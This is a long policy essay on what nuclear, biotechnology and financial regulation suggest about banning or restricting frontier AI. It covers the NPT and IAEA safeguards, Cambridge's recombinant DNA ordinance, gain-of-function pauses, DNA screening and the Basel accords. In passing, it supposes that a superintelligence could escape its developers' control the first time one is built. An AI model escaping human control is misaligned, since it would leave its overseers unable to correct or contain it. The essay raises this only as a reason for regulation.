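The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member agrees not to have nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. In return, it may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and expect help with it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

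The treaty binds companies only indirectly. A Japanese company that makes reactor fuel reports its stocks to the Japanese government, which keeps national accounts and sends them to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit the plant to count, weigh and sample the material, and they use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. If the company breaks the rules, Japan prosecutes it. If the government itself cheats, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council.

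The accounts depend on a simple sum:

M = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

M, the material unaccounted for, should be zero apart from measurement errors. If a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors need cameras and seals as well as accounts.

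In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, but so did American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan, which gave those countries less reason to build their own bombs.

### Iraq and the secret sites

Iraq joined the treaty and let inspectors visit the nuclear material it had declared. Meanwhile, it was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at undeclared sites. One method relied on large electromagnets, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. American scientists had published much of the technology because they thought nobody would want it. Inspectors discovered the size of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

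The IAEA had concentrated on checking the nuclear material that countries declared, so a country could pass its inspections and cheat somewhere else. In 1997 the agency approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to deal with this. Countries that accept it must tell the IAEA about uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges and other parts of the nuclear industry, even where there is no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that may contain traces of secret work.

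The Protocol also requires a government to make "every reasonable effort" to tell the IAEA about privately funded research on enrichment and on separating plutonium from used fuel, even when the researchers have no nuclear material. This is probably the closest that nuclear inspection comes to what MIRI wants for AI algorithms, but it requires governments only to disclose the research, not to prohibit it. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force, but joining is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse.

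### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

The next failure involved private sellers. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor for Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and used them in its bomb programme. He and his associates later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

The network used regulatory arbitrage, buying and making parts wherever the rules were weak or nobody checked. A factory in Malaysia machined centrifuge components, and a trading company in Dubai arranged shipments. The Malaysian company said it did not know what the parts were for. Each business handled one piece of the work, and several of the governments involved had no law that clearly forbade it. In October 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying some of the components to Libya, which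 soon gave up its weapons programme.

In April 2004 the Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which binds every member of the United Nations. Each country must ban private parties from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must control related materials and exports. The Council imposed these duties without negotiating a new treaty, so they also bind countries that had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

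Resolution 1540 is therefore a worldwide ban on private conduct. It succeeded politically because no major government wanted private groups to have these weapons, and it took nothing away from the governments that already had them. Private nuclear research remains legal, and each country writes and enforces its own laws. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export control law only in 2010, and many poorer countries have done less.

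A resolution like this could require every country to criminalise unlicensed training of very large AI models, which would close some of the gaps that local rules leave. But the United States and China would both have to let it pass, and it would restrict companies that their governments regard as national assets, whereas hardly anyone regarded Khan's customers that way.

### California's moratorium

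In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. The United States still has no permanent disposal site for it, so a condition that sounded reasonable turned the moratorium into a nearly permanent ban. An AI moratorium that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety could also become nearly permanent.

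Two power companies sued, arguing that nuclear regulation belonged to the federal government. The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). It held that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, but that states could decide whether a power plant made economic sense. California had argued that plants were a bad investment because they might have to shut down if they had nowhere to put their waste. The Court accepted this reason and declined to investigate whether legislators had really been worried about safety.

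If Congress gave the federal government sole authority over frontier AI safety, a state might similarly lose the power to forbid dangerous models but still be able to refuse data centres because they raise electricity bills. This division would seem odd to anyone mainly worried about superintelligence, but it would suit many of the towns that have restricted data centres so far.

The moratorium kept new reactors out of California, but Californians could still use nuclear power made elsewhere. Californian utilities own about a quarter of Palo Verde, a large plant in Arizona that opened in the 1980s. A local rule was enough for people who didn't want a reactor or its waste nearby, but it had little effect on the industry as a whole. Local rules are also easier to undo. Wisconsin, Kentucky and West Virginia have repealed their own restrictions on new reactors.

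### What the rules cost

American reactors became much more expensive from the late 1960s onwards, and people still argue about how far regulation was to blame. Regulators changed their requirements while companies were building, especially after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. Delay alone was expensive because companies borrowed heavily. If a company spends evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate r, its costs grow by roughly:

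(1 + r) ^ (T ÷ 2)

At 10% interest, a plant that takes six years to build costs about 1.33 times the money spent on construction. If it takes 12 years, it costs 1.77 times the money spent on construction, so the total rises by a third even if construction spending stays the same.

But regulation doesn't explain all of the delay or the cost. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT studied five decades of American plants and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase in building costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of those soft costs came from safety rules, but poor management and falling productivity also contributed. South Korea regulated its reactors too, but its building costs fell for much of the time that American costs were rising. It built similar designs repeatedly, while American companies kept changing theirs.

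Regulation therefore probably raised costs substantially, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. People also died from the pollution of coal plants that ran instead of reactors. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, two climate scientists, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had already prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. If excessive rules prevented many more reactors from being built, they may have caused far more deaths than they prevented. An AI ban could likewise cause deaths by delaying medical advances, although its supporters expect the accident it would prevent to be much worse than a meltdown.

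### Who gained power

The 1946 Act gave five commissioners control over an entire field of science. Congress added some protections. The commissioners had to be civilians in practice, the Senate had to confirm them, and they had to refuse commercial licences that would help one company build a monopoly. But secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge their decisions. In 1954 the Commission removed Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. He was the best-known critic inside the government monopoly, and the decision ended his influence and left him nowhere else to continue the work.

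The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five governments keep their nuclear weapons while committing them to negotiate disarmament. More than fifty years after it took effect, all five still have them. Countries without weapons accepted this partly because they also feared their neighbours getting the bomb, but many of them resent it. An AI treaty that let those now leading in AI keep their most capable models while stopping everyone else from building similar ones would invite the same resentment.

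### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them stress that AI differs from nuclear technology because it is software with countless ordinary uses, companies lead its development, and governments can't easily see what others are doing. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which policies would not work for AI.

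The most important difference between regulating nuclear weapons and regulating AI is the physical material involved. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since AI developers need them and few factories can make them. Mauricio Baker, in a work Hatz reviews, argues that verification could be about as manageable for AI as it has been for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips and prepared early. But chips don't give off radiation, and companies use them for many harmless purposes. The number of chips needed for a given AI model also falls every year, while physics limits how far the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb can fall.

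AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. Inspectors may notice if someone takes plutonium from a plant because less is left behind, but someone can copy a model without removing the original. The non-proliferation system mostly relies on making material hard to get, so it offers little help once a dangerous model has leaked.

Governments controlled nuclear weapons research from the start. The 1946 ban affected an industry that hardly existed, whereas a ban on frontier AI research would stop companies that already have customers, investors and considerable political influence. Scientists around the world also know most of the methods behind AI, though companies keep some of the best ones secret. Zaidi and Dafoe add that everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city. People disagree more about the danger from AI.

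They also point out that a country gains less by staying ahead in nuclear weapons than in AI. Once a country can survive an attack and still destroy its enemy, extra warheads add little, so a limit is easier to accept. AI has no obvious point at which more capable systems stop being useful. Some of the researchers Hatz reviews think the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other, and that a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the leading powers see restraint as in their own interest.

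Ordinary reactor regulation may be easier to copy. Hatz finds that researchers are fairly optimistic about borrowing domestic safety rules, such as requiring developers to show that a risk is below a set limit, report incidents and carry insurance. These rules don't require a world authority or a ban on private work, but they do require a way to measure the risk. Reactor engineers can calculate how hot a core will get if a pump fails, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate whether a model will escape their control.

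## What biotechnology regulation shows

Biologists in the 1970s couldn't calculate the risks of their work either. They had learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, and nobody knew whether this could create a new disease. Universities did most of the early work and start-ups soon followed, so the field resembled AI more closely than nuclear weapons research did.

Governments have since regulated biology through funding conditions, city permits, criminal penalties and treaties. The table also includes the main chemical weapons treaty because it has inspectors, which the biological weapons treaty lacks.

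| Rule | Whom it bound | What private parties could still do |
|---|---|---|
| **US recombinant DNA guidelines (1976)** | Researchers with federal money | Anything, though most companies followed the guidelines by choice |
| **Cambridge ordinance (1977)** | Everyone doing such work in the city | All but the riskiest experiments, under city oversight |
| **UN declaration on human cloning (2005)** | Nobody | Whatever their own country allowed |
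| **US pause on risky virus research (2014–2017)** | Researchers with federal money | The same experiments with private money |
| **US DNA screening policy (2026)** | Researchers with federal money | Buy DNA from companies that don't screen orders |
| **Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975)** | Governments that joined, which must then bind people on their territory | Peaceful research, without international inspection |
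| **Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997)** | Governments that joined, which must then bind people on their territory | Peaceful production, with declarations and inspections |

### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the first would give bacteria resistance to a drug they didn't already resist, and the second would attach genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Scientists worried especially about viruses that can cause cancer, according to *Trust in Science*.

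Western researchers appear to have kept to the pause until February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most were American scientists, but Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that companies and government agencies also sent representatives. The meeting ended the general pause and recommended that most experiments go ahead with precautions matched to their supposed danger.

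These promises didn't last long without official backing. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalled that by 1976 the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". If AI companies' promises weaken as quickly, the White House accord may not restrain its signatories for long.

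In June 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with air locks and showers. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria that would rarely survive outside the laboratory.

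The NIH could withdraw a grant from anyone who broke the guidelines, and other federal agencies soon imposed the same conditions. The government couldn't use this penalty against companies that didn't take federal money. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, Johnson (1982) found that most companies had decided to comply anyway. They had good reasons to, since many worked with university scientists who had to follow the guidelines, and open defiance would have strengthened the case for a law.

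In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could bind everyone. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills that session, with proposals ranging from laboratory licences to a total moratorium pending a risk assessment. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

The guidelines needed correcting within six months but had no procedure for revision. Hearings, lawsuits and environmental reviews prevented almost any change for two and a half years. Fredrickson thought the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines should have consulted more experts on infection. Those experts would have known that *E. coli* K-12, the bacterium used in about 80% of the experiments, was very unlikely to start an epidemic. The NIH began to relax the rules in 1979 and exempted most work with K-12 in 1981.

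An AI regulator could avoid the first mistake by including an amendment procedure from the start. Settling the safety question through small, contained experiments, as biologists did, would be harder for AI. Supporters of an AI ban doubt that anyone could safely contain a superintelligence long enough to study it. Funding conditions would also have little effect on frontier AI, because investors pay for most of it.

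### Cambridge makes its own rules

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, and a local newspaper reported the dispute. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, called public hearings. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology regulation in the Boston area, Scheffler (2025) argues that Vellucci turned a question of national research policy into one of local public health. Cities already had broad powers over public health, so Cambridge could act without federal permission.

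On 7 July the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Scheffler writes that it covered all recombinant DNA work. But *Current Opinion* (1976), in the magazine *Science for the People*, complained at the time that the moratorium stopped only P3 and P4 experiments and let supposedly safer ones continue at Harvard and MIT. The magazine belonged to a left-wing group of scientists who wanted a wider moratorium.

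The council also appointed a review board of residents. The members included a doctor, a clerk from a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and spent 25 hours discussing it. They then agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

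The council passed these rules by nine votes to none in February 1977. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to "all recombinant DNA experiments" in the city, whoever paid for them. Its main requirements were:

- Laboratories had to follow the NIH guidelines, write a safety manual and train their staff.
- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened bacteria.
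- Laboratories had to test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They also had to try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines.
- Nobody could do experiments that the NIH considered too dangerous for a P3 laboratory.

The ordinance combined a small ban with targeted rules for everything else. The city adopted the federal guidelines, so it did not have to write most of the scientific standards itself. A city committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories. The fine for violations was only $200 a day, but the health commissioner could also close a laboratory, which was a much greater threat.

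Some researchers took their work elsewhere. Until Harvard finished its laboratory, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT, Cold Spring Harbor in New York or further away. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and co-founder of the company Biogen, did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, the British biological warfare research centre, because he feared delays in Cambridge.

### The city extends its rules to companies

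When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, Cambridge's rules had almost disappeared. The city had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978 while revising its laws, and the committee had too few members to function. Biogen told the city about the mistake and helped negotiate a replacement.

Biogen wanted rules it could rely on, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building. It accepted inspections, health checks for workers and fees to pay for enforcement. But it refused to have its whole permit reconsidered every year, since the city could then have closed the plant after the company had built it.

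The new rules had to deal with industrial quantities. A university experiment usually grew less than 10 litres of bacteria, but a factory might grow thousands. If a whole batch escaped, the number of bacteria surviving outside would be roughly:

N = V × d × s

Here V is the volume, d the number of bacteria per litre and s the fraction that survive. The NIH's standard for specially weakened strains allowed about one survivor in 100 million. At that rate, a fairly dense culture of 10¹² bacteria per litre would leave 100,000 survivors in 10 litres and 10 million in 1,000 litres. A limit on volume, like a compute threshold, is easy to check in advance, but volume indicates little about whether the organisms are harmful.

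The council approved the expanded ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, the ordinance allowed large-scale work under NIH guidelines, with yearly inspections and an enforcement staff paid for by the companies and universities. One councillor asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?"

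The next year a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria were harmless, but its president took water samples from the sewers. The spill didn't stop Biogen from expanding. By then the city wanted jobs and tax revenue. Vellucci privately told the head of another biotechnology company that he would "roast" him at a public hearing but wanted the company to come to the city.

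The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of the ordinance, names corporations explicitly and makes permits renewable every year. It bans work at the highest containment level and requires laboratories to report a potentially hazardous release within 24 hours.

### Did the ordinance create the biotechnology boom?

Cambridge Day reported in June 2026 that 130 biotechnology companies held Cambridge city permits. By 2024, about 90 communities in the Boston area had their own recombinant DNA rules, many based on Cambridge's. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's ordinance, the strictest in the country, unexpectedly made the city friendly to business and "anchored the industry" there.

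Scheffler's research in company records partly supports them. Biogen's finance chief preferred Cambridge because the political battle there was over, while the outcome in nearby cities was still uncertain. The Genetics Institute, another company, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting, the city began to consider a complete ban, and the company gave up on the site. It found a laboratory in Boston, met more opposition there and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

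Known rules also helped companies borrow. A biotechnology laboratory could cost four times as much as an ordinary office and was hard to convert to another use, so banks didn't want a city to shut it down later. Lenders and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had gone through the approval process.

But Biogen's records show that it had another reason for choosing Cambridge, as its American advisers said that being near MIT or Harvard was "of key importance". The universities supplied founders, staff and ideas, and would probably have attracted companies even without an ordinance. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) also mentions this pool of talent. Massachusetts later put hundreds of millions of dollars into the industry, and large drug companies moved research to the area.

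California's biotechnology industry grew just as impressively under looser local rules. Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville, next to Berkeley, because it expected Berkeley to regulate. When Emeryville made its own rules, the company stayed and hoped the city wouldn't enforce them.

No one can know how Cambridge would have developed without the ordinance, but its experience suggests that a strict local rule doesn't necessarily drive an industry away if companies have a clear route to approval. That experience is much weaker evidence about a ban on frontier AI, because Cambridge permanently banned only work that few companies needed to do.

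### Bans on cloning and gene-edited babies

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of human beings. In 2001, for example, Britain made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, but it continued to license the cloning of embryos for research.

Nearly every government at the United Nations opposed cloning babies, so a treaty banning it looked achievable. But the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning for research, and countries including Britain and China refused. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all human cloning that is "incompatible with human dignity", which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Supporters of the broader ban had helped prevent a narrower one that almost every government wanted.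 The Sanders-Casar bill carries a similar risk because it combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI.

The United States has no federal law against cloning people, although several states ban it. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a baby. National bans may have helped prevent this, but the method is also inefficient and dangerous. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 cloned embryos. Few people want to use cloning, whereas AI developers have far more customers, so a ban on their work would have to overcome much stronger demand.

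Gene-editing rules did not stop one determined researcher in China. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade this but carried no clear criminal penalty. Prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China then changed its criminal law to cover implanting edited or cloned embryos.

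He Jiankui's prison sentence probably discouraged others, but it came after the gene-edited babies had been born. His team had also used forged ethics documents, so the review that should have stopped the project didn't. A law that punishes people afterwards can still reduce harm when each violation affects a few patients, but it would be a poor defence against a superintelligence that could escape the first time someone built it.

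Companies may also look for a country that allows what others forbid. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up researching embryo editing, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

### Pauses on risky virus research

In 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers wanted to learn whether the virus could evolve to spread between people. Critics feared that an accident or a terrorist could release it. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. The Dutch government required the scientist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing his method, much as American officials had once required export licences for cryptography.

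In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make the viruses behind influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals. Such experiments are a form of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities. The pause affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later let ten continue. The government asked privately funded researchers to join the pause but didn't require them to. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews.

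The COVID-19 pandemic made the subject more political. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and the government suspended 40 projects. About half of them were on tuberculosis, which spreads fairly slowly and is usually treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

A permanent policy followed in July 2026. It forbids funding for seven kinds of experiment, including making a pathogen more transmissible and reviving extinct ones such as the 1918 flu. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the old system relied mainly on lists of pathogens, while the new policy looks at an experiment's possible outcomes, whatever biological agent it uses. Researchers whose work might fall under the ban can still get funding after an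 outside review. Those who break the rules can lose federal support for up to five years.

The broader definition closes loopholes but makes it hard for scientists to know in advance what it covers. In the article that 虎嗅网 republished, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls on risky experiments, said the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. An AI ban defined by outcomes would have the same problem.

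Research institutions that take federal money must also monitor some of their privately funded work. But a company with no federal money can do the forbidden experiments unless another law prevents it. In a 2025 order, Trump asked for a plan to deal with such research, though only Congress could create a general ban.

### The call not to build mirror life

The 2026 funding policy covers mirror organisms. Proteins and DNA have a particular handedness, as gloves do. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and natural predators might be unable to digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Several of the 38 had worked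 towards making mirror cells.

Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky experiments and welcomes the mirror-life restriction, points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that it appears only in a footnote. No government has yet banned mirror life by law, according to 虎嗅网, and scientists disagree about whether one should.

A ban on making mirror cells, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, would be easier to write than a ban on superintelligence, because chemists can tell a molecule from its mirror image, while there is no agreed test for superintelligence. Building a mirror cell would probably take at least another decade, and companies can make mirror molecules for drugs without one. Scientists are therefore giving up something that few companies are trying to sell.

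### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists can order custom DNA sequences from companies. Since 2009, a group of suppliers has voluntarily checked customers and compared their orders with known dangerous sequences. If an order looks suspicious, the supplier investigates before deciding whether to fill it. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order. He wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

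On 5 November 2026 the US government set a new condition for federal research funding. Researchers who receive it must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen their customers and orders. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the policy will take effect in stages over 340 days.

Several biosecurity experts called the policy progress but pointed to gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that it covers only federally funded researchers and DNA sequences of at least 50 base pairs. Gronvall added that it doesn't cover machines already in use or other ways of altering an organism. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to carry out much of the policy but isn't guaranteed enough money to do so.

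NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend DNA screening rules to private buyers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would do this by requiring all suppliers to screen (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking Congress to pass such a law. Martin Hellman, whose cryptography papers worried the NSA in the 1970s, also signed it, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

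Screening DNA orders leaves most biological research legal and controls something researchers need to buy. Chip controls work similarly, except that people can make DNA at home with a benchtop machine but can't make advanced AI chips there.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that making screening a requirement for selling to the American market might also spread it around the world through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. A foreign company that doesn't sell to Americans could still ignore American rules.

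### Why chemical weapons have inspectors and biological ones don't

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped bring the treaty into force in 1975 while secretly expanding its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug organisation. Biopreparat and related institutes employed tens of thousands of people.

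In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Diplomats later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose companies' trade secrets.

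The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and a staff of inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Companies that handle certain chemicals must report them to their government, which passes the information to the OPCW. Inspectors can then visit the plant, check its records and take samples. The company can cover equipment or restrict access to protect trade secrets if it shows another way that it is following the rules. Small research laboratories don't have to declare their work if they make less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals.

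The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections in 2019, the last full year before the pandemic. About 5,000 sites were open to inspection, so at that rate the average site would be inspected roughly once every 20 years, although inspectors went to the riskiest sites more often. By July 2023, members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

That figure doesn't include weapons that governments hid. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but investigators found that its forces later used sarin. In 2025, after the government fell, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites in Syria might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, far more than the government had declared. No country demanded a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site in the treaty's first 25 years.

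Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones, partly because an army needs tonnes of chemicals but can grow bacteria from a single vial. Frontier training resembles chemical production in needing a large plant that inspectors can find. A finished model is more like the vial of bacteria and is much harder to control.

Treaties between governments can also fail to stop private groups. Japan had already joined the Biological Weapons Convention when the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons there in the early 1990s. Those attempts failed, but in 1995 the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people.

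### What the rules cost

The early DNA rules delayed experiments and made some researchers travel to do them. They don't seem to have held back the industry for long, since human insulin from engineered bacteria reached patients in 1982. Genentech, the company behind it, avoided many of the restrictions by building the insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells.

Cambridge Day reports that recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis anywhere. Much of the early caution was therefore probably unnecessary, but scientists couldn't have known that in 1974. This doesn't mean that fears about AI will prove just as exaggerated. Biologists relaxed their rules because new evidence showed that the risk was small, and AI developers would need similar evidence about their own systems.

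The newer restrictions on virus research may have greater drawbacks. A suspended tuberculosis project might have led to a treatment, but nobody can count the treatments that scientists didn't discover or the accidents that the suspension prevented. Both sides can therefore claim large benefits with little risk that evidence will contradict them.

### Who gained power

In the 1970s, control of recombinant DNA research stayed mostly with the NIH and the scientists it funded. After complaints that researchers were regulating themselves, the NIH added more members from outside biology to its advisory committee. Cambridge gave residents more influence and created a committee that still decides which companies get permits.

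Industry also gained influence over local rules. By the 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade group, was offering towns a model ordinance. In 2009 it began rating communities from bronze to platinum on their readiness for biotechnology, and a town could improve its chances of platinum by copying Cambridge's rules. This may have helped towns adopt sensible standards, but it also gave companies a large part in writing the rules they had to follow. Hopkins sees a similar danger of regulatory capture in DNA screening.

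Funding conditions give the president power. Trump's order could suspend 40 projects without a vote in Congress, and a later president could restart them just as easily.

The chemical and biological weapons treaties apply the same ban to every member, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a few countries keep nuclear weapons that the others must give up. Many governments had decided that chemical and biological weapons were of little military use, so they lost less by giving them up than they would have by giving up nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could also set the same limit for every country, but the countries furthest ahead would lose the most by agreeing to it.

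## What financial regulation shows

Finance is probably the best-measured test of local rules. Banks report their lending and stock exchanges publish prices every day, so economists can often estimate how far a rule changed what companies did. Nobody can do that for secret weapons programmes, or for experiments that biologists decided not to run. Private companies run most of finance, as they do frontier AI research. They can move money abroad in seconds, and a bank failure in one country can harm people in many others. Frontier AI research could also cause harm across borders.

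The rules in the table range from a national ban to standards with no legal force. None of them is a treaty.

| Rule | Whom it bound | What private parties could still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Basel capital standards (since 1988)** | Nobody directly, but national regulators apply them to banks | Lend and invest, with enough capital |
| **FATF lists (since 2000)** | Nobody directly, but banks avoid listed countries | Deal with most listed countries after extra checks |
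| **US preemption of state lending laws (2004)** | States, which could no longer apply these laws to national banks | Make the restricted loans, if they were national banks |
| **Short-selling bans (2008–09)** | People trading certain shares in each country | Sell shares they owned, and often bet through options |
| **China's bitcoin-mining ban (2021)** | Everyone in China | Mine in another country |

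### A committee without legal force

On 26 June 1974 West German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day but never received the dollars they were due in New York, where it was still morning. The New York interbank market came to a standstill, and several other institutions nearly collapsed, according to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*. German officials had the power to close the bank but no duty to protect the foreign banks that had traded with it.

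The central bank governors of the main industrial countries responded at the end of 1974 by creating the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Switzerland. It has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. Its first agreement, in 1975, divided supervision of a bank's foreign offices between the home and host countries.

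The committee's best-known rule came in 1988 and concerns capital, the money that shareholders have put into a bank or left in it. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 had shown how little of it some large banks had, as BIS's *History* explains. Under the 1988 accord, a bank's capital K had to satisfy:

K ≥ 8% × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the bank's loans and investments, and w₁ to wₙ are weights for how risky each is. A loan to a company had a weight of 100%, most mortgages 50%, and a loan to a rich country's government zero. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital to lend $100 million to companies, $4 million to lend it to home buyers, and nothing to lend it to the West German government.

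The Basel Committee can't make anyone adopt its standards. Political responsibility for financial rules stays with "domestic policymakers", as the BIS puts it. Even so, more than 100 countries adopted the 1988 accord, although only about a dozen had negotiated it.

Access to New York and London explains much of this. The United States and Britain agreed on a joint capital standard in January 1987, before the committee had settled on one. Both countries might then have applied their standard to foreign banks, including Japanese banks, which were growing fast with little capital. This gave Japan good reason to help write a common rule. Since 1991, a foreign bank that wants to open an American branch has normally had to show that a regulator at home supervises the whole bank. Congress added this condition after the collapse of BCCI, a bank that had divided its business between Luxembourg and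 the Cayman Islands so that no country supervised all of it.

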